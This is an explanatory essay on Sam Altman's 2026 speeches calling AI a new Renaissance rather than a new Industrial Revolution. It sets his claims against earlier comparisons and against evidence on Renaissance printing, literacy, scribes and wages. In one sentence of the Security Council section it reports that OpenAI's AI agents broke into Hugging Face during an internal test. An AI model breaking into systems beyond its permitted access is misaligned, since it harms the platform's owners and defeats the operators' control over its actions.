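# Sam Altman's claim that AI should be a new Renaissance, not a new Industrial Revolution

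## What Altman said at the UN, at DevDay and afterwards

In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) should be a new Renaissance rather than a new Industrial Revolution, to which people often compare it. In his view, AI at its best gives people more ability to make, discover and decide things, and does not turn them into cogs in a machine. He made slightly different versions of the claim to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, at OpenAI's own conference on 29 September and at a conference of Amazon's cloud-computing business on 1 December.

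The Renaissance was the period of European history from about 1350 to 1600, famous for its art, its learning and, from about 1450, its printing. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine and factory production, which came first in Britain, from about 1760 to 1840. "Renaissance" refers mainly to a change in what people painted, wrote and knew, while "Industrial Revolution" refers mainly to a change in how they made goods, so comparing the two doesn't make clear what AI is supposed to share with either.

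Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission, according to Webex's conference page *Frontier Models & AI*, was to build general-purpose AI for the benefit of all humanity. The company is now best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman's dislike of automation for its own sake predates the Renaissance speeches. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a note on the company's direction. TechRadar took the title of its article, *entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, from the note, but suggested that the note's main purpose might be to make OpenAI look magnanimous before it sold shares to the public. The same suspicion applies to the later speeches, though a claim that serves a company's interests can still be right.

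### The Security Council, 23 September

Altman spoke in New York at a UN Security Council meeting that France had convened. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He spoke second, after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman told the foreign ministers in the room that the moment called for "extreme care".

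ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Altman's comparison in full. He told the Council, "We have a choice in front of us." AI could either resemble "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery", he said, or bring the "upheaval and disarray" of another industrial revolution.

Altman treats both outcomes as possible and presents them as a choice for "us" to make, rather than as a forecast. The choice is lopsided because he pairs the Renaissance with two of its attractions and the Industrial Revolution with two of its costs, including disarray, which nobody on the Security Council was going to defend. His sentence has some content only once one asks which features of each period helped or harmed people, and which people.

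*OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), gives the fullest account of the rest of the speech. By this account, Altman said that the best version of AI gives people more agency in a complicated world. It does not make them cogs in the machine or optimise life until the parts that need people have disappeared. He added that there are many things AI cannot and should not automate.

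"Cannot" and "should not" are different claims, and there is a slight tension between them. No one has to refrain from automating what AI is unable to do, but anything it can do, or soon will, stays in human hands only if somebody with the power to automate it decides not to. As models improve, keeping things in human hands depends more on "should not". Phoenix's account does not list the things Altman had in mind, so it is hard to say how much he was ruling out.

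Altman said AI should help researchers discover, doctors heal, teachers teach, founders start companies and communities solve their problems. OpenAI may be one of the builders, he said, but it is not the hero of the story and should not steer people's judgement or values. As an example of discovery, he told the Council that a few weeks earlier an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. He said the purpose of such results is to equip people to find new knowledge and use it, for instance in medicine.

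Altman returned to the theme of choice at the end. "We are at a crossroads," he said. On one path, power is concentrated, decisions are opaque, and people feel that AI is "something being done to them". On the other, AI "works for people", who help to decide its course through democratic institutions and live more as they choose. The contrast is now between people who have a say and people who do not, rather than between creativity and disorder. A future full of paintings, proofs and new medicines could fit the phrase about creativity and discovery but still be on the first path, if a handful of companies made every important decision.

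Altman described two dangers at most length, loss of human control over AI and the concentration of power. Both fit the crossroads better than they fit the Industrial Revolution as most people picture it. He asked for common safety standards in response, and insisted that "people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making", according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). In the published accounts, he came closest to discussing ordinary working life in his remark about cogs.

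In his UN address the day before Altman's, President Donald Trump said he would not stifle AI, which he said was going to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". ABC News contrasted his rejection of global AI rules with calls for international cooperation from Altman and from Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Trump meant the comparison as praise. To him the Industrial Revolution stood for growth and national strength, while to Altman the same eighty years stood for disorder.

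### DevDay, 29 September

DevDay is OpenAI's yearly conference for programmers and firms that build products on its models. Six days after the UN speech, Altman gave the opening address in San Francisco to an audience of 2,500. OpenAI had just shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its results in safety tests. Altman mostly discussed new products, but he also announced that OpenAI now had what he called an AI research intern.

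This time he went further against the industrial comparison than he had in New York. CNN Chile's *CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026) carried a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, which gave his words in translation. Altman said that people usually talk about AI as a new Industrial Revolution, and that he found this rather unpleasant (*desagradable*). If the translation is fair, he was objecting on grounds of taste or values and not saying that the comparison is inaccurate, since a person may find a comparison unpleasant precisely because it fits.

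According to EFE's summary, Altman said the best version of AI should resemble a Renaissance, not an Industrial Revolution aimed at turning people into cogs. The technology should give its users more power and more creative tools instead of trying to automate essential areas of human life. *Sam Altman pidió una IA que potencie las capacidades humanas* (2026), from the Argentine business site iProfesional, reports that he wants AI to widen human abilities and not *only* automate tasks. EFE's wording puts some parts of life off limits to automation, which agrees with what Altman had told the Security Council, but iProfesional's would let a company automate as much as it liked, provided it also handed out good tools.

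For the end of the address there is English. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, quotes Altman's last thought on what AI might become. "If we get this right," he said, the future "can be more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution". (The words "the future" are Constantin's, put in to complete the sentence.)

In New York, Altman had presented a choice, but now he stated a condition. The claim was modest, because he said "can" and not "will": getting this right would make a Renaissance possible but wouldn't guarantee it. If getting it right just means ending up with the good outcome, the sentence is true whatever happens and we learn nothing from it. It is more informative when read with the UN speech, where Altman said what he thought had to go well: humans have to keep control of the models, power has to stay out of a few hands, and individuals have to be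 able to use the technology for their own ends. If "this" refers to those requirements, the claim could turn out false. Perhaps people could keep control of AI and spread its benefits widely, and still find their working days duller and more closely supervised than before.

The headlines left out some of this. CNN Chile ran EFE's report, which has "should resemble", but wrote in its headline that AI *will* drive a new Renaissance and not an Industrial Revolution. The next day, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color did the same in *Sam Altman* (2026), putting the prediction after Altman's name and a colon in the headline, as if he had said it. iProfesional's editors were more careful and wrote that he had *asked for* this kind of AI. By 9 October, Koopman (2026) had turned the claim into one about what the world needs in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*,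 and answered in the same headline that the world really needs another Industrial Revolution.

Altman's words at DevDay, as far as they are available in English, are closer to a wish than a prediction. Evidence that AI is replacing workers would count against a prediction, but it may only show how urgent the wish is.

### Las Vegas, 1 December

Nine weeks later Altman appeared on stage with Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), at re:Invent, its yearly conference. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency PTI, says that he called the pace of progress "astonishing" and said AI was fuelling a "new renaissance". He expected the acceleration to last through 2027. He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe,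 and would help push back the frontiers of knowledge and discover new science.

If PTI reported him faithfully, Altman was now saying that the Renaissance had started, no longer presenting it as one side of a choice or a reward for getting things right. But the evidence for this last step is thinner than for the other two. PTI quotes only the words "new renaissance", and "is fuelling" is the agency's own wording. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, also has the phrase in quotation marks, in a headline which adds that this new renaissance *could* shake up everything we know about AI. It is clear enough that Altman used the expression in Las Vegas, but less clear whether he meant that the renaissance had already begun.

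This need not contradict what he said in September, since AI may already be speeding up discovery and may yet cause upheaval. The change of emphasis is more interesting than the change of tense. At the UN, the measure of a Renaissance was whether people would have more agency and not be cogs, but in the report from Las Vegas it is what the models can do and how soon. An extraordinary year for science might leave most people's abilities and working lives unchanged, or worse.

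The shift also changes how a critic could show that Altman is wrong. If Altman is offering a choice, the critic has to argue that one of the options was never really available, or that the people addressed have no power to choose it. If he is stating a condition, the critic has to show that the world met it and the promised result did not follow, which might take decades. A description of the present is much easier to test, because anyone can check it now against what has happened to jobs, skills, art and research since AI systems came into wide use.

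### What "expanding human capabilities" could mean

To run that check we need some terms that are sharper than cogs and Renaissances.

A job is a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, writes up notes and calms frightened patients. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that a person did, as when software writes the nurse's notes from a recording. In augmentation, a person still does the task but uses a machine to do it better or faster, as when a nurse takes blood with the help of a scanner that makes the patient's veins visible.

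Automation and augmentation can both happen in the same job on the same morning, so it is often a mistake to ask whether AI automates or augments *nurses*. Automation also isn't always bad for the person whose task it takes over. The same note-writing software might give a nurse an extra hour with patients, or it might lead the hospital to decide that it can manage with fewer nurses.

The idea of expanding human capabilities is vaguer than either term. It could mean at least three things:

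- Assisted output is what a person can produce with the tool in hand.
- Unaided skill is what the same person can do when somebody takes the tool away.
- Control over work is how far a person decides what to do, how to do it and at what pace.

Suppose a translator starts using an AI system that drafts each page for her to correct. Her assisted output may well double. Her unaided skill may improve if she studies the drafts and questions them, but if she mostly clicks "accept", she may find after a year or two that she struggles to write a good page alone. Her control over her work depends on who she works for. If she has her own clients, she can take the time saved as a free afternoon or spend it on a novel she has always wanted to translate. If she works for an agency, it may double her quota, pay her less per page and forbid her to depart from the machine's draft without giving a reason.

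The three also need different measurements. Researchers can measure assisted output by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. Unaided skill shows up only in a test without the tool, preferably some months later. To assess control over work, researchers have to look at who sets the targets and methods, or ask the workers. Large gains in assisted output don't show whether unaided skill or control over work has changed.

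AI agents further complicate the idea of assisted output. If someone types one sentence and receives a finished legal brief, her assisted output is enormous by the definition above, but she has contributed very little and the system has done nearly all of a lawyer's work. This is close to automation, and it seems strained to call her more capable, except in the way a rich man with a large staff is capable. A useful check is to ask how much worse the result would have been without her.

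Altman's remarks draw on all three meanings without separating them. Doctors who heal and researchers who make discoveries with AI's help are mostly examples of assisted output. He also told the Security Council that AI can help people learn, and learning should give people some skill that they keep without the tool. His references to agency and the freedom to live as one chooses concern control.

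A worker can be a cog and still produce a lot. Someone who tends a fast machine may make far more in a day than any craftsman, but at a speed and by a method that someone else has chosen, so higher output alone cannot show that AI is on the Renaissance side of Altman's comparison. AI might raise what people produce while lowering both their skill and their say in how they work. That would be a time of both discovery and cogs, a possibility that Altman's "either" and "or" exclude.

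## Earlier comparisons of AI with the Industrial Revolution

At DevDay in September 2026, Altman complained that people usually talk about AI as a new Industrial Revolution. He had made the comparison himself since at least 2020, most often to calm people who feared for their jobs. He first said he preferred the Renaissance comparison well over a year before DevDay.

### Altman on jobs, 2020 to 2024

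In February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, Altman spoke at a San Francisco conference on large-scale computing organised by Rescale. According to Rescale's transcript, *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, he counted three great technological revolutions so far, the agricultural, the industrial and the computer, and expected AI to be bigger than all three combined. His interviewer brought up *Pandemonium*, a book of first-hand accounts from the Industrial Revolution, in which people feared that machines would take over the world. Altman answered, "They all said that hundreds of years ago now and we're still here." He added that people back then could hardly have imagined the job of computer programmer, and that we are no better at imagining the jobs that will follow AI.

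The two halves of this answer are in tension, because if AI really is bigger than three revolutions combined, what happened after one of them is weak evidence about what will happen next. Altman partly admitted this by saying both that this time is different and that everything has happened before. "We're still here" also offers little reassurance, since it would be true of the descendants however much their ancestors had suffered from the machines.

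In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman put AI fourth in the same series but concluded that governments would have to share out the wealth. He expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so he wanted to tax those assets and pay the proceeds to everyone. He used the industrial comparison to show how large the change would be, not as a reason to share the wealth.

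On 23 September 2024, exactly two years before his speech to the Security Council, Altman published *The Intelligence Age* (2024). He wrote that technology had brought people from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then to the Industrial Age, and that an Intelligence Age came next. Anyone who accepts this sequence will mostly want to know how to reach the next age. Altman's answer was to build many more chips and power plants, because otherwise people would fight wars over AI and it would become mostly a tool for the rich.

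Altman expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think. For those that disappear, he gave the example of the lamplighter. Nobody today wishes to be one, he wrote, and a lamplighter who could see our world would find its prosperity unimaginable. This is surely right, but it shows only that later generations gain. The people who worry about AI today are in the position of a fifty-year-old lamplighter who lost his job to electric light, needed another one that winter, and never saw the later prosperity.

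Altman was more guarded later that year, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. TelecomTalk, a telecommunications news site, quotes him telling an interviewer that society had been through the Industrial Revolution and the computer revolution, and that "it's not always obvious what the pluses and minuses are going to be". He expected AI to improve many jobs, make some worse and eliminate others. This is his most defensible use of the comparison, because he inferred only that people living through such a change cannot see how it will turn out.

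### The switch to the Renaissance, and back

In a tweet in the spring of 2025, Altman predicted that AI would be "more like the Renaissance than the Industrial Revolution", but he did not elaborate. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just leveled up*, the editor Graham Barlow considered what he might have meant. Altman might have been thinking of the pictures that people were making with ChatGPT's new image generator. He might also have meant that the change would be gradual, as the Renaissance was, though Barlow saw nothing gradual about AI. Barlow himself guessed that AI would change how people think and see the world, not just how efficiently they work.

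Altman soon gave a reason in a *Financial Times* interview, which The Irish Times also published as *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025). He said he used to think AI was as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, but that an "explosion in creativity" now made the Renaissance a better analogy. OpenAI had just released a stronger reasoning model, o3, and users had posted a great many images online in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

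He may have had other motives, such as a wish for friendlier associations, but this is the one he gave. His preference at least came before the worst of the hostility towards him, since he tweeted it a year earlier. In April 2026 his San Francisco home came under attack twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire. The authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI. In *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that experts likened the moment to the Industrial Revolution.

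His reason also shifted the comparison from the size of AI's effects to what people do with the technology. "As consequential as" could describe harmful effects as well as good ones. Altman has kept returning to creativity. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), published about two weeks before the UN speech, he described would-be founders who have a plan but no technical skill. He used to find this ridiculous, like having a great idea for a song and only needing someone with a guitar to make it. Now, he said, a whole generation was trying out ideas faster than ever. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a rise in assisted output, because the founders still lack the technical skill themselves.

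In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman compared AI's effect on jobs to that of the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, and that "if history is any guide" people would find new things to do and want. He gave job change after the industrial revolution as a "good recent example". He added that the world would be getting rich so quickly that it could seriously consider policies it never could before.

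The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* compared Altman's essay with Dario Amodei's forecast of 20 per cent unemployment. It sided cautiously with Altman, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the wider economy. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to the appeal to history. He wrote that people cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes away what they need to live, and that they cannot "adapt" their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. After the Industrial Revolution, machines outdid human muscle, but people could still sell their judgement and their skill with words. If AI outdoes people at those too, the Industrial Revolution no longer shows where the new jobs would come from. Altman's answer in his essay is that people care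 about other people and not very much about machines. That may well protect nurses and actors, but it is less clear that people care whether a person or a machine prepares their tax return.

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Altman joking that he was "still waiting for that promise from the industrial revolution" of a four-hour working week and afternoons on the beach with the children. He meant to reassure people that work will not run out, because they seem to want unlimited stuff and like to be useful. His joke was also a concession that the gains from machines had not produced nearly as much free time as people had hoped for.

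### OpenAI's case for government, 2026

Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) is a transcript of Altman's speech at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Technology always disrupts jobs," he said. "We always find new and better things to do." He was repeating the earlier lesson without naming the Industrial Revolution. He also told The Indian Express, in an interview that NDTV's *'We'll Find New Things To Do'* reported, that people had panicked about jobs in every technological revolution and then found new ones. The speech shows that he was making his argument about agency before he connected it to the Renaissance. He said that AI should extend individual human will, that tools and wealth are not enough without "agency and power", and that the world can either empower people or concentrate power. This was much of what he would tell the Security Council seven months later.

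Altman's colleague Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the industrial comparison more thought than Altman had. In an event transcript that OpenAI (2026) posted on 26 February, Achiam says that AI "rhymes" with the agricultural, industrial, computer and internet revolutions, because each introduced a new kind of technology that let people change many things at once. None was uniformly good. Industrialisation made food and goods far cheaper to produce, but it also polluted the air and water, and city dwellers may have been sicker than before. Society gradually solved such problems by identifying them, arguing about them and setting new standards, and Achiam hopes it will do the same with AI.

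Achiam then pointed out that AI is developing much faster than earlier technologies did, which makes this hope harder to hold. By his reckoning, the agricultural revolution took a few millennia, the industrial one a few centuries and the internet a couple of decades, whereas AI went from producing near-gibberish in 2015 to working on hard research problems in 2025. (The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have lasted about eighty years, but AI is faster on either count.) The repair he described depends on people having time to notice the harm and agree on a remedy. He sensibly concluded that governments may need new or larger social safety nets, in case markets and workers cannot adjust quickly enough.

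OpenAI took this further in April 2026 with a policy paper, which it presents in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). "Industrial policy" here means government steering of the economy. In the long extracts quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI argues that earlier technological transitions eventually brought more prosperity but "required proactive political choices" to spread it. After the move to the Industrial Age, Americans got labour protections, safety standards, safety nets and wider schooling through the reforms of the Progressive Era, around 1900, and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. OpenAI argues that the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would need even more ambitious measures.

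This is nearly the reverse of the lamplighter argument. In the 2024 argument, people adapted and prosperity followed, while in the paper, prosperity reached most people because they voted for governments that spread it. OpenAI's newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, drew the hopeful lesson that democratic societies can respond to upheaval "with ambition". But the response in the paper's example was slow. The technologies it names are electricity, the combustion engine and mass production, and electric power had been on sale in American cities for about fifty years when Roosevelt took office, by which time a worker of 1885 would have been long retired or dead.

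Altman likened the ideas to the New Deal. Critics in Fortune (2026) doubted the comparison, and the headline repeated their charge that the proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They pointed to a political group's lobbying against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and accused OpenAI of intimidating people who supported a similar bill in California. Gardels also thought readers should be wary of a company's self-interest, but found the paper more visionary than anything politicians had produced. This disagreement is about how far OpenAI wants governments to act on the history, not whether that history is right.

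### What others wanted from the comparison

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls data centres "AI factories" because they take in electricity and data and produce text and images. He uses the industrial comparison to argue for investment. In his view, a country that would not want to import all its manufactured goods should not want to import all its intelligence either, and it will need chips to produce its own. Trump made a similar comparison when he boasted at the UN that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

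Pope Leo XIV used the comparison for nearly the opposite purpose. Soon after his election in May 2025, he explained that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the condition of workers in industrial society. He described AI as another industrial revolution, in which the Church had to defend human dignity, justice and labour. Huang's comparison is about what factories produce and the Pope's is about the people who work in them, so a listener could accept both. This is one reason why simply calling AI a new Industrial Revolution settles little.

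Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AI as larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, but he has also talked of a renaissance. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in February that Hassabis expected one after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years. He therefore expects an industrial revolution and then a renaissance, which Altman later presented to the Security Council as alternatives. If Hassabis is right, a government that wants the renaissance has to get people through the shakeout first.

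### Earlier talk of a new Renaissance

The idea that we live in a second Renaissance is older than the present AI boom. Ian Goldin and Chris Kutarna made it the theme of their 2016 book *Age of Discovery*, which compares today's digital networks to the printing press. They describe a Renaissance that also had epidemics, religious extremists and widening gaps between rich and poor, and they draw warnings as well as encouragement from it.

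Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought the comparison to the UN Security Council before Altman did. The Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024) lists him among the speakers on 19 December 2024. LeCun told the Council that people often say AI is enabling the next industrial revolution, but he thought its effect might be more like that of the printing press. In the transcript in *By amplifying human intelligence*, he says that AI may bring "not just a new industrial revolution, but a new renaissance". LeCun was suggesting that AI may bring both, whereas Altman would ask the Council to choose between them.

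LeCun was also more specific about what the renaissance would require. He argued that the most capable models would have to be free and open source, so that people everywhere could adapt them to their own languages and values. He thought many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control what their citizens read and see. The argument suited his employer, Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models, but it still offers an explanation of how AI could resemble printing, which nobody could monopolize after a few decades.

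### Speed, disruption and government

Policymakers who used either period as a guide would expect change to take generations, but AI companies expect it much sooner. The Renaissance took about 250 years and the Industrial Revolution about eighty, while Altman said in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution is more candid about disruption than comparing it with the Renaissance. People who hear that AI is a new Industrial Revolution will expect whole trades to disappear, as Altman does. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that he was not a "long-term jobs doomer" but that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment". Most people will associate a new Renaissance with painters and inventors, which gives a bookkeeper, for example, little reason to start saving or to ask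 her union what it plans to do.

The two comparisons differ most in what they imply governments should do. The Industrial Revolution is associated with familiar remedies, such as limits on working hours, safety inspectors and unemployment insurance, and OpenAI drew on these in April. People don't associate the Renaissance with comparable worker protections, so a politician who prefers Altman's new comparison has to justify them some other way. The common safety standards that Altman asked for at the UN would do little for a bookkeeper who loses work to a model that meets them.

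## What the Renaissance did for ordinary people's abilities

Among Renaissance innovations, printing has the best claim to have made ordinary people more capable, since few of them owned paintings or met philosophers. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. By 1500, about 200 European cities had presses. Yann LeCun had printing in mind when he told the UN Security Council in 2024 that AI may bring a new renaissance. Printing is also the fairest place to look for evidence in Altman's favour.

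### How printing extended ability

A scribe copied one book at a time, but a printer who had set a page in type could print hundreds of copies of it. The historian Alexander Lee, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, quotes Benedetto Brugnoli, a scholar of the time, who reckoned that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred could once copy in a year. If Brugnoli was right, each printer produced more than sixty times as many books as a scribe had.

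Books therefore became much cheaper. *Information Technology and Economic Change*, by the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), estimates that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. His preliminary paper *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019) reports that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's by the mid-1500s. This probably exaggerates the change, because the same paper estimates that prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year. Over ninety years, that would reduce the price to about a ninth, not to a 250th as the wage comparison implies. Dittmar may be comparing large, expensive books of 1460 with small, cheap ones of 1550. Still, at a ninth of the old price, many people could afford a book for the first time.

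Competition between printers made books cheaper. In an article for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when one more printing firm set up there. Guilds controlled most urban trades, but their rules didn't cover printing, so newcomers were free to enter the trade.

Cheaper books attracted new kinds of readers. The main buyers were merchants, lawyers, teachers and better-off craftsmen. Cities began to run schools for children who would never learn Latin, and printers published more books in the languages their customers spoke. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, found that the share of titles in languages other than Latin rose from around 30 per cent in 1500 to almost 60 per cent in 1600.

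Printed books also let people teach themselves. The first known printed book of mathematics, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade, and its author said they had often asked him to write one. By 1550, hundreds of merchants' manuals had followed, covering currency conversion, interest, profit shares and bookkeeping. Dittmar tells the story of Thomas Platter, a penniless wanderer who began school at eighteen. Platter remembered a classroom where nobody had a printed book, so the teacher had to dictate each text before anyone could discuss it. He later worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer. Few people rose as far as Platter, and he could hardly have tried to do so before printing.

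Print also made errors easier to find and correct. A scribe who corrected a mistake corrected only one copy, and the next scribe could add new ones. With print, readers in Paris and Basel had the same page in front of them, so they could point out a wrong line to each other or to the printer, who could then fix it in every copy of the next edition. The Antwerp mapmaker Abraham Ortelius asked the readers of his 1570 atlas for corrections and used them. This benefit wasn't obvious at first. In 1470 the scholar Niccolò Perotti complained that the books in circulation were so inaccurate that it would have been better never to print them. According to Engelsberg Ideas, a bad edition of Ovid from Bologna drove a far better one off the market just because it came out first.

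Finally, readers could combine ideas from different places. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein complained in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* that scholars had written much about the origins of Gutenberg's invention but little about its consequences. She later argued that being able to compare and recombine ideas mattered especially for science. An astronomer who once had to travel to see a second set of planetary tables could now keep both sets on his desk and notice that they disagreed.

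Ideas still travelled less freely than this suggests, because books were heavy and could be ruined by damp. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Printers often found it cheaper to reprint a book than to import it, and people who lived far from a press depended on what pedlars brought.

### Printing and the growth of cities

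If books were this hard to move, cities with presses should have gained more than cities without them. Dittmar compared the two to measure the effect of printing. Income records hardly exist for individual cities, so he used population instead. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who mostly came for work and wages.

Cities that got a printing press before 1501 grew by about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities that did not. The gap was about the same after accounting for other advantages, such as a harbour, a university or a royal court.

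Dittmar found that the future printing cities had not grown reliably faster than other cities in the century before printing, which suggests that printers weren't simply going to cities that were already growing. But clever printers might still have picked cities that were about to grow.

So he looked for something that affected whether a city got a press but had nothing to do with the city's prospects, and he settled on distance from Mainz. Printers cast their type from a secret mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody is known to have published instructions until 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. As they spread out from Mainz, they reached nearby cities first. Being close to Mainz made a clear difference to how fast a city grew only after printing began.

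Dittmar then estimated the effect of a press using only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz explains, a method economists call an instrumental variable. He estimated that a press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth. When he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, he found no reliable effect for any of them. It seems that being near Gutenberg mattered, not just being near an important city.

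This is strong evidence that printing helped cities grow, but the figure of 78 is very rough. The usual margin of error runs from about 1 point to more than 200, so the lower estimate of 20 is safer to cite. Most of the gain went to ports, while the advantage among inland cities was small and may have been zero. This fits the idea that merchants' manuals account for much of the gain, since people in ports had the most use for them, but it also means the result depends heavily on sixteen ports with presses. Other economic historians have found no sign that printing raised productivity across whole countries.

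Even a large effect on cities would not show whether ordinary people became more capable. A city can double in size because its thriving merchants need porters, and the porters may be glad of the work without gaining any new abilities.

### Who could read

Only people who could read could gain from books directly. The historian David Cressy estimated literacy in England by counting who signed documents and who only made a mark. By this measure, about one man in ten and one woman in a hundred were literate around 1500. By the 1640s, nearly two centuries after Gutenberg, roughly three men in ten and one woman in ten were. Class mattered as much as sex. Almost all gentlemen and most of the more prosperous farmers could sign their names, but only about one labourer in seven could. Paul Grendler estimates that a third of men and about an eighth of women were literate in 1587 in Venice, the printing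 capital of Europe.

These figures probably understate how many people could read. Schools taught reading before writing, so many people, and especially women, could read a prayer book but not sign their names. People who couldn't read heard books read aloud. Even so, throughout the Renaissance, most people in Europe couldn't read printed books, the period's main new tool, for themselves.

### What happened to the scribes

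Printing most obviously threatened scribes. Filippo de Strata, a friar in Venice who copied manuscripts himself, called the printing press a whore and asked the city's ruler to ban it. He believed foreign printers had come to put scribes out of a job. He also complained about errors in printed books and about uneducated people reading the Bible unsupervised. Those complaints sound more like a professional defending his position, though he was right about the errors.

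*The war against printing* describes scribes as still much in demand decades after the first presses, partly because rich collectors thought manuscripts more beautiful. According to the encyclopedia article *Printing and Publishing*, manuscript production had fallen steeply by about 1475, but authors went on publishing in handwriting for another three hundred years, for example to avoid the censor. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, then went back to working as a scribe when his press failed. His failure was not unusual. Of the hundred or so printing houses that worked in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade.

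Printing also created less skilled work for scribes. Printers produced huge numbers of indulgences, Church certificates that reduced the punishment for sins, with blanks for the details. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass points out that these called for a new sort of scribe, who needed to know only how to fill in a name, a date and a place, rather than how to copy a Latin Bible. Anyone who counted only jobs would miss this deskilling, because scribes still had work but needed less skill to do it.

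### Builders' wages

For most working people, what a day's pay would buy mattered more than the price of books. The best-known record, by the economic historians Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins, compares English builders' pay with the price of a basket of everyday goods over seven centuries. They set both at 100 for the years 1451 to 1475 because prices were stable then, according to the University of Oregon's *Prices and Wages in England, 1260-1600*. By their estimate, a builder's daily wage bought roughly half as much in the 1590s as in the 1470s. Building workers' wages in Alsace, Vienna and Valencia had a similar fall in buying power.

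Food prices rose much faster than wages because Europe's population was recovering from the Black Death, the plague of the 1340s, and more people were competing for the same land and work. Printing didn't cause this. Silver from the Americas pushed prices up further, and so did English kings who put less silver in their coins. The 1470s are also an unusually high starting point for wages, since the plague had made labour scarce. English historians used to call the fifteenth century, not the sixteenth, the golden age of the labourer.

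Later historians have doubted whether families' living standards rose and fell with a builder's daily wage, partly because the number of days people worked may have changed. Gregory Clark assumed it stayed the same when he estimated English incomes from wages. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017) reject this assumption and base their own estimates on what the economy produced. If people worked more days as pay fell, their yearly income held up better than their daily wage. But having to work more days for the same income would still be a loss of control over work.

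Another problem is that most households did not live on wages. In *An apology for unreal wages*, Geens compared the purchasing power of builders' pay in the southern Low Countries with their position in the tax lists, and confirmed that builders were an exceptional group. The same prices that hurt bricklayers benefited farmers with grain to sell. Wages in Antwerp also held up much better than in England.

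The loss of half therefore probably overstates the decline for the population as a whole, and some historians see slow gains in England and the Low Countries well before 1800. None of them finds anything like the sudden rise in wealth that Altman expects from AI. Whatever happened to wages in the Industrial Revolution, a labourer would have had no reason to prefer the Renaissance for its pay.

### Who paid for art and inquiry

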